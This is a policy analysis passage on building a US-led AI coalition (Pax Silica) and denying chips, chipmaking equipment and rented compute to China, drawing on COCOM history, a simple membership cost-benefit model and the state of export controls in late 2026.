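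Washington appears to have chosen members mainly for what they can contribute. The Atlantic Council lists Australia's minerals, India's engineers, Sweden's 5G equipment, and the energy and capital of Qatar and the UAE. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

Democracy was not a requirement for joining Pax Silica. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies without competitive national elections, and Kazakhstan, which The National includes in its June list of members, is an authoritarian republic. Singapore holds elections, but one party has governed it since 1959. The head of Taiwan's trade promotion council nonetheless called Pax Silica an alliance for "like-minded, democratic countries", as quoted in *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026).

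#### What members have promised

Pax Silica binds its members to very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments affirm shared aims, encourage joint projects and recognise that they should cooperate to protect sensitive technologies. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no export quotas, deadlines, inspections, penalties or procedure for expelling anyone. It does not name China or mention democracy.

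On 15 November 2026, ten members (the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE) went a little further and issued the San Francisco Declaration at a meeting in that city. They set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, and called protecting AI supply chains a "shared endeavour", according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). Business Today describes the declaration more strongly, as a commitment to improve safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of AI technology that could give someone a military or intelligence advantage. Neither report mentions a penalty for members that fail to do so.

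The ten also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The official documents refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", a name that President Trump introduced by executive order. Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE state news agency WAM. A useful early result would be a list of goods that every member agrees to control. If the groups produce only investment announcements, Pax Silica will remain a trade initiative.

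Only three of the five chokepoint states signed in San Francisco. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not, and Taiwan has never signed the original declaration either.

#### Where Taiwan stands

Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica as a "non-signatory participant", probably because most members do not formally recognise it as a state and China punishes governments that treat it as one. In January 2026 Taiwan reached a separate agreement with the United States on AI, chips and drones, and the State Department called it a "vital partner", according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*.

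Taiwan's government presents the island as a democratic and reliable supplier and has signalled that it will share the benefits of its chip industry with like-minded partners, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). TSMC can keep supplying American firms and refusing Chinese ones whether or not Taiwan signs anything. Taiwan's absence from the formal group matters more when members make decisions, because it leaves the government with less influence over rules it will have to enforce.

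#### How far this is from a coalition strategy

Pax Silica has members and a leader, but its stated purpose differs from that of a coalition formed to gain time for safety work. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs it, said America had to win the AI race by producing the best technology, making American-led systems the global default and securing its supply chains. He did not present the lead as a way to gain time for safety work.

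Pax Silica may even work against safety rules. Helberg told members in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". When India joined, it and the United States promised to promote regulation that favours innovation, in contrast to what they called fear-based regimes. O'Keefe and Amodei both want coalition members to impose compulsory safety standards on frontier developers, so building on the pact would mean changing its policy as well as adding to it.

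Pax Silica also doesn't require anyone to withhold chips from China. The Atlantic Council sees it as an attempt to build an economic order, in which such denial is only one possible part. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers in India nevertheless expected a "club" whose members could enforce the semiconductor chokepoints. Pax Silica could become such a club, because the governments now meet regularly and have begun to agree on what is sensitive, but so far they have agreed to the least burdensome parts.

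### Why members leave

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1984 how allies fear both abandonment and entrapment. Heavy dependence on an ally makes a state worry that it will be deserted, while a firm commitment makes it worry that it will be dragged into a conflict it does not want. Reassuring an ally about one danger tends to make the other worse, so a coalition leader cannot solve the problem simply by promising more.

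Taiwan has the most obvious reason to fear abandonment. Trump has called American arms sales to the island a "very good negotiating chip", according to Fair Observer's *Taiwan's Fate*, and he has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip industry. Days after the San Francisco signing, he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi raised Taiwan. But Trump's administration has also approved an $11 billion arms package, and such mixed signals are themselves a problem for a government deciding how much to risk on Washington's behalf.

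South Korea has experienced something closer to entrapment. After it agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China restricted tourism and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, which had provided the land. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory-chip makers, have factories in China, so they will be among the easiest targets for retaliation if the coalition tightens its controls.

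#### What happened to COCOM

The third reason to leave is lost sales, for which there is a long record from the Cold War. COCOM, the Western export-control committee that O'Keefe took as a starting point, operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, near the end, Australia. It met in Paris and had no founding treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, which each government enforced under its own law, and exceptions required everyone's consent.

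The committee lasted 45 years, longer than any AI coalition is likely to need. Circumstances outside its rules helped hold it together. Western Europe feared the Soviet army and depended on American protection. At first it also depended on American aid, which Congress threatened to cut off if a recipient shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Even so, COCOM members defied controls they thought unreasonable. During the Korean War, they had restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the business back and announced in 1957 that it would drop the extra restrictions, and most of the others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, backed the firms that honoured their contracts, and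 the administration gave up within about five months.

Companies could also cheat without their governments' approval. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler model.

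An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in late 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials and acted only in 1987, when American pressure had become intense. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred both parent companies from US government contracts.

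The sale was worth about $17 million, while American officials estimated that it would cost billions to regain the ability to track quieter Soviet submarines. Some analysts thought this estimate was exaggerated, because the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Either way, the case shows that a firm may break the rules for a small gain and that a coalition may take a long time to find out. A coalition that relies on exporters' declarations also needs inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

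COCOM dissolved in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each member free to approve exports that others oppose. An AI coalition would have a harder task than COCOM, because the Soviet Union was never as large a customer as China is today.

#### ASML's Chinese customers

China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, behind Taiwan at 32 per cent and South Korea at 31 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML earned about €8.4 billion from equipment that quarter, so its Chinese customers paid roughly €1.9 billion. A year earlier, China's share was 42 per cent, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

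ASML expects China's share for all of 2026 to be about 20 per cent. IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) applies this figure to total sales, which would make it about €9 billion. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) applies it to machines alone, which would make it closer to €6.4 billion if machines bring in the same proportion of revenue all year as in the third quarter.

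These sales explain why the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, both signed the Pax Silica Declaration and lobbied against the MATCH Act on a trip to Washington in June. The bill would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. Those machines bring in about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for the year, according to a Dutch financial newspaper cited in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML's most advanced machines have been off limits to China since 2019.

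Dutch ministers hoped that joining Pax Silica would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough, but joining has not settled the dispute so far. On 26 November, with a vote in Congress approaching, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026) described the government's latest warning to Washington as one of its strongest yet.

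The Dutch argument concerns both ASML's profits and wider damage. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, another company based in the Netherlands, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Gore-Langton notes that ending the servicing of ASML's machines in China could likewise stall much of the world's chip production, including chips unrelated to frontier AI.

Giving up business in China may cost ASML less now than it would have in recent years. The company expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, so it could use some of the production capacity now serving China to supply other customers. It could not redirect all of it, because Chinese customers buy older models and pay for servicing, while much of the new demand is for the newest machines. Washington would have a better chance of winning Dutch consent to restrictions during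 such a shortage than after it ends.

### When membership pays

Suppose a state values access to the coalition's chips, models and markets at 10 units a year, but loses 6 units a year by being a member, through reduced sales and Chinese retaliation. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of actually receiving the access, it stays, because the expected benefit of 9 units exceeds the loss, but if it thinks the chance is only 50 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 5 and it leaves.

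In general, a state with no better offer stays when *r* × *B* > *C*, where *r* is the reliability of access, *B* is its value and *C* is the cost of membership. Here the state needs a reliability above 60 per cent. That threshold moves when the circumstances change:

| Circumstance | Calculation | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 10*r* > 6 | 60% |
| China or another club offers a deal worth 2 | 10*r* − 6 > 2 | 80% |
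| Losing access does 4 units of damage, because firms have come to depend on it | 10*r* − 4(1 − *r*) > 6 | About 71% |
| The coalition imposes a penalty of 2 on states that leave | 10*r* − 6 > −2 | 40% |

Washington can keep a hesitant member by making access more valuable, paying part of the cost or making access more reliable. In the basic case, at 50 per cent reliability, the coalition would have to raise the value of access above 12 to keep the state as a member. Greater reliability could also keep it without any extra chips, but the United States would have to accept limits on its freedom to cut allies off.

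Doubts about American commitment have helped delay Pax Silica's first big industrial project. The Philippines has offered 1,620 hectares at New Clark City for a manufacturing hub, and its development agency had hoped to sign the agreement in November 2026. Trump visited Manila that month, but the two governments did not sign. In *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026), Best Chang, who leads a Taiwanese business association in the Philippines, says most of the firms he has spoken to are interested but want signed agreements and concrete American commitments before they invest. Local opposition has also slowed the project.

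Penalties can also keep members in a coalition, and the MATCH Act would work somewhat like one. If the United States could block ASML's sales whatever the Dutch government decided, the Netherlands would lose the revenue whether or not it stayed in the coalition. That might work for several years, but it would also give ASML a reason to design American parts out of its machines and other governments a reason to avoid American technology from the start.

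The example leaves out how members affect one another. If South Korea started selling its best memory to China, Japan's own restrictions would still cost it money but would achieve less. Each departure therefore makes the next one more likely. An early sign of trouble would be a chokepoint state approving exports that the others have refused, or demanding compensation for sales lost to a competitor.

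### A club of middle powers

Middle powers are states that have real strength in AI, chips or markets but cannot match the United States or China alone. They could join Washington's coalition, stay on their own or form a club with one another. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* finds that American allies fear a "kill switch" that would let the United States shut down their AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. It recommends that Washington work with systems its allies have helped to build, instead of selling them purely American ones.

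*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a more ambitious proposal. Published before India's AI summit in February 2026, it proposes that the EU bring together countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would first fund joint research into new kinds of AI, including AI for robots, in the hope of finding a cheaper way to build frontier AI. They would also share computing capacity. The EU plans to put €20 billion into "gigafactories", data centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips, and it could open them to partners in return for money and access to the partners' own data centres. The club would then offer its AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

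Other advocates have more modest aims. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities, but argues that middle powers can preserve a meaningful degree of choice by working together. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers full independence in AI unattainable and recommends partnerships that combine different strengths.

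The first objection to the club is its small size. ECFR itself estimates that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else. It thinks catching up would probably be too expensive for any one middle power. Pooling budgets helps, but even a cheaper method would probably need a lot of computing power to become competitive. Europe's gigafactories would also very likely use American-designed chips, so the club would still need Washington's permission to buy them.

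The coalition's members also want different things. Japan and India prefer light regulation, which is why ECFR would start with development and leave governance for later. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, so they could not easily join a coalition that the US government regarded as hostile. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, notes that middle powers do not currently pool their resources to gain leverage over the United States and China. It suggests that they work with leading companies on smaller, cheaper models, and it argues that the UAE chose to align with America from a position of strength. If countries can make individual deals like that one, those in the best position have less reason to wait for a coalition.

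China also has an interest in which side middle powers choose. Wang, in *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, cites a Chinese academic who thinks European technological sovereignty may prove an "illusion" and urges Beijing to use Trump's second term to make Chinese products indispensable to middle powers. The EU seems to be hedging. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration shortly after the European Commission adopted a package of measures for technological sovereignty (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

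The club looks much more useful for bargaining with Washington than for replacing it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold three of the five main chokepoints. Negotiating together, they could offer to restrict sales to China in return for guaranteed access to American models and long notice before any cut-off. In the invented example, this would raise *r*. Their leverage is limited because ASML's EUV machines contain light sources made in California and a real confrontation would hurt both sides.

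A club of middle powers could not end the acute risk period without the United States. It would have no control over the American and Chinese companies at the frontier, and if its own research succeeded, it would add another competitor to the race. The club would be more useful inside a US-led coalition, because the United States would find it harder to ignore members that could credibly threaten to leave together.

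## Denying chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members

Denial means withholding chips, chipmaking equipment or access to models from states outside the coalition. The United States has tried this on China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023, so there are about four years of evidence on how it works. China still makes only a small fraction as many AI chips as America and its allies do. But its best models are not far behind theirs, partly because Chinese companies have found other ways to use American chips.

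### What China cannot buy freely

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates AI chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same score. Exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China generally requires a licence, as does exporting some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size.

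A fast processor also needs a fast supply of data, or it will spend much of its time waiting. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, provides that supply. BIS added this memory to its control list in December 2024, along with more chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

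China could avoid both restrictions by making its own chips and memory, so the coalition also restricts chipmaking machines. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can still print fine patterns if the factory exposes each layer several times, though this takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, relies on DUV machines from ASML and Nikon for its 7-nanometre chips, and no Chinese company makes an equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

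Chipmaking machines need engineers and spare parts to keep working. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. Since the coalition cannot take back machines it has already sold, withholding service is the main way it can still limit their use.

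### How American law applies to foreign goods

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so a ban on exports from the United States would not cover either. The "foreign direct product rule" extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). A Taiwanese chip can fall under American law because the factory used American tools or software to make it. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks prosecution and being placed on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that others may not supply without a licence.

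Washington could legally act without its allies' consent, but it needs their help to investigate violations and enforce the controls. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's records and question its engineers, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security has no police powers in the Netherlands. Companies can also design American parts out of their products, as the previous dispute over ASML suggests. And allied governments can back firms that defy Washington, as Thatcher's government did over the Soviet gas pipeline.

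The European Union already objects to the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American equipment controls to allied companies. On 30 November 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported Dutch opposition to the bill. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He also said that Europe's controls were effective and had no leakage, which American supporters of the bill dispute. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in publicising allied quarrels, but it was relaying a Politico report.

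### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. These defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been evading the rules through intermediaries.

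At first the controls cost American toolmakers sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. The United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. BIS then widened its own equipment list, apparently to match theirs. But each government wrote its own rules, and the Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict servicing.

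The Biden administration's three-tier AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which India and the UAE disliked, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except eighteen allies and partners. China and other arms-embargoed states could expect a refusal. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Without a licence, a buyer could still obtain chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies with permission to build data centres around the world had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

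The framework would have slowed the construction of data centres for Chinese customers in South-East Asia. But in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The older controls on China remained, and BIS did not replace the framework until November 2026.

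In August 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain weaker chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory.

The January 2026 rule for H200 sales required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and limited China to half as many chips as American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Because the chips passed through the United States, the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. Officials seem to have hoped that selling China an older chip would slow its drive for chip independence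 while keeping the newest ones out of its reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### The position in December 2026

By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

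Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, in the quarter ending on 25 October. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments, without giving a reason. The halt may be temporary. According to the roundup, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the loudest advocate of selling to China, had resigned five days before the announcement, but got his job back eleven days after resigning, after Trump lobbied the board.

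Megaspeed also features in the crackdown on smuggling. On 5 November Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He had approved such action at least twice before that year, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department had resisted, according to Axios's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war.

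The missing order was only one obstacle. As of 11 November, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest gap in more than a decade. The administration had held off listing over 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

Congress now wants to take some of these decisions away from the president. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, lawmakers were still arguing over how far the final bill should go.

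The MATCH Act would ban the export of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, to anyone in China. It would also normally bar the plants of five named Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from getting new equipment, parts or servicing. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent rules. If it failed, the United States would impose them through the foreign direct product rule.

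| Item | Position in early December 2026 | What the pending bills would change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | The US refuses to license sales to China | OVERWATCH would let Congress block any future licence |
| H200 chips | The US licenses approved buyers, but Nvidia has announced a halt and China restricts imports | OVERWATCH would let Congress block licences |
| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch and Japanese firms need their own governments' permission for the more advanced models | MATCH would ban sales throughout China |
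| Servicing in advanced Chinese plants | American firms may not do it; Dutch and Japanese firms may | MATCH would end it at five companies |
| Chips sold to third countries | BIS requires checks on buyers | The Chip Security Act would require location tracking |
| Chips rented to Chinese firms abroad | Large arrangements need a licence under a new BIS rule | The separate Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority |

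### How large the compute gap is

The best-known estimates appear in *2028* (2026), an essay in which Anthropic, a competitor of Chinese developers, argues for tighter controls. The essay cites an analysis of product roadmaps which projected that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if America tightened its restrictions. The essay gives no margin of error for these figures.

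The comparison with Huawei adds up each company's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's TPP. A roadmap is reasonable evidence of how fast a planned chip will be, but weaker evidence of how many a factory will make, because output depends on how much equipment works and what share of the chips are faulty. TPP ignores memory and the connections between chips, which both affect training. The two companies don't account for all the chips their countries use. Google and Amazon make their own chips, Huawei has Chinese competitors, and China also uses imported, smuggled or rented chips.

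Huawei's output could grow even as it falls from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output tripled in the same year, Huawei's would grow by half. The coalition's lead depends on this ratio, but the acute risk period also depends on the absolute amount of compute China has, since China may acquire enough to train a dangerous model even as it falls further behind.

The 11-fold figure covers whole countries and is a forecast of what would happen under stronger controls. It does not measure the effect of existing controls, which would require estimating how much compute China would have had without any.

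The lead in time that a compute advantage gives depends on how fast compute is growing. If the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader has *R* times as much as its rival, the rival reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* / ln *g* years. If *g* is 4, an 11-fold American advantage over China gives a lead of about 21 months. But if America divided its chips equally among four companies while China gave all of its chips to one, each American company would have only a 2.75-fold advantage, or a lead of about nine months. The growth rate is an assumption, and better algorithms or copying would shorten both leads.

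Anthropic estimates that America leads China by several months or more. It attributes the small gap to China's talented researchers, their use of American chips despite the controls, and distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if governments stop the last two. Critics argue that the controls do not work very well. In 2025, the libertarian magazine *Reason* pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January model performed comparably to ChatGPT with less advanced chips.

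DeepSeek is now a weaker example, because US officials and news reports have since said that it trained a later model on chips that the US bans from sale to China. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Such patterns might identify the chips, but not whether a company smuggled them or rented them abroad.

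Chinese executives provide better evidence that the chip shortage matters. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that BIS's November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China". He has a motive to complain about the rule, but his statement contradicts Chinese officials, who generally prefer to call the controls futile.

### Smuggling

The known smuggling cases range from a few hundred chips to whole data centres. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with exporting about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips, for which they had received more than $3.89 million from China (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). In a much bigger case cited by Anthropic, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Huang conceded to congressional investigators on 1 December 2026 that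 some Nvidia chips had reached China, but said the company had never knowingly sold to smugglers (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments. These can expose a smuggling route, but they do not show where other chips are a year after delivery. Location checks on the chips themselves could show that. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

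Location checks would do little about chips already in China, and someone would still have to act on the results. The long delay in adding known smuggling companies to the Entity List is a more immediate problem, since BIS can list them without any new technology. A coalition would also need cooperation from Singapore and Malaysia, whose customs officers can open crates and check the contents against the paperwork.

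### Rented data centres

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can use one in Malaysia over the internet. In October 2023, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say explicitly whether this covered computing power sold as a service, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in the few years to early 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel compared this to Meta's entire worldwide capacity at the start of 2024 and said that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

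This may be the largest leak. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that November's rule against it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would come to less than $10 billion a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a debate confined to H200 licences leaves out most of the chips at stake. Nvidia says it will lose no revenue overall, because other customers are waiting for its newest products.

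BIS released the rule on 16 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The limit also applies across "linked" data centres that share work. Operators already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

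The rule should make it hard to train a frontier model in a rented data centre, because that takes many thousands of connected chips. A company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places, enough to run many copies of a finished model. It could also conceal its identity by renting through a subsidiary. BIS tries to prevent this by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre cannot provide enough information about its customers.

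The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, because a cloud provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. Congress could settle most of that argument by passing the bill, but it has not done so.

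### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a company skip some of the computing and research that went into that model. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and that OpenAI and Google have also condemned it. These companies are well placed to detect distillation because they see the traffic on their own systems, but they also have reason to emphasise it because they lose money to cheaper competitors.

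Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. Outsiders cannot distill a model they have never been able to use, so a company that kept its best system private for six months would be protected from distillation for that long, but most companies need the revenue from releasing their best system.

Anthropic wants Congress to declare such distillation illegal and make it easier for American laboratories to share information about attacks. It also says tighter chip controls would help, because a company needs a lot of compute to train on the answers it has collected. American law alone will not stop a company in Beijing, so the laboratories have to do most of the prevention themselves, by identifying false accounts without shutting out honest customers.

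### Does denial help Huawei?

Huang argues that excluding Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and make better chips. Some evidence supports this. Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has become good enough for many commercial uses. Huang also wants Chinese programmers to keep writing software for American hardware.

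But China's effort to replace foreign chips began well before the controls. The government launched its main chip investment fund in 2014 and its "Made in China 2025" programme a year later. When Washington reopened the market to the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out, which suggests that Huawei would have had a protected market under either policy. A defender of Huang could reply that Beijing became so suspicious of American suppliers only because America had cut it off before, though there is no way to test this.

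The objection is more persuasive for chips than for chipmaking equipment. Denying Nvidia's chips to China sends customers to Huawei, but denying equipment limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. If the coalition denied only chips, it would be helping its rival develop. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 suggest that the limits on production have so far mattered more than the customers Huawei has gained, though these forecasts come from people who favour the controls.

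This could change in the 2030s. If powerful AI takes longer than Amodei expects, that may be when the coalition most needs the controls. Warning signs would include Chinese factories making high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, a Chinese lithography machine in volume production, or Huawei's output rising relative to Nvidia's. Denial would then have given the coalition a few extra years but left it without its main bargaining tool.

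### Gaining time and making threats

A coalition that denies chips to China to gain time should keep the controls in place whatever China does, and does not need to say what would end them. But if the aim is to change China's behaviour, the coalition has to state a condition for lifting the controls, and China has to believe that it will get the chips if it meets that condition, because otherwise it has no reason to comply.

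The official purpose of current American controls is to limit China's military modernisation, and no BIS rule offers to end them if China accepts, for example, inspections of its largest training runs. The conditions on H200 sales apply to particular buyers and shipments.

When the United States has relaxed the controls, it has usually done so as part of wider dealings with China. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The H200 decision followed Trump's meeting with Xi. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that they will get chips by making trade concessions rather than by showing restraint in AI.

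Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands and Japan, both American allies, can avoid unilateral American action by adopting equivalent controls within 150 days.

Even with a clear condition, chips make an awkward reward because the coalition cannot take them back. If China admitted inspectors, received a million chips and then expelled the inspectors, it would still have the chips. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once. A coalition that wanted to bargain could therefore let Chinese firms rent chips under supervision while refusing to sell them. BIS could license such rentals under the November rule, although it wrote the rule to close a loophole.

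The pending bills would make denial more useful for gaining time but less useful for bargaining. If the MATCH Act passes, no future president could lift its equipment controls alone, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing could no longer get the controls removed through a trade deal with the White House, but American negotiators could no longer offer to remove them. Congress could let negotiators make that offer by writing the conditions for lifting the controls into the law. For instance, it could permit sales once international inspectors had certified China's regulation of frontier AI, which is close to Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement.

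## Deciding how large a lead is needed and how to spend it

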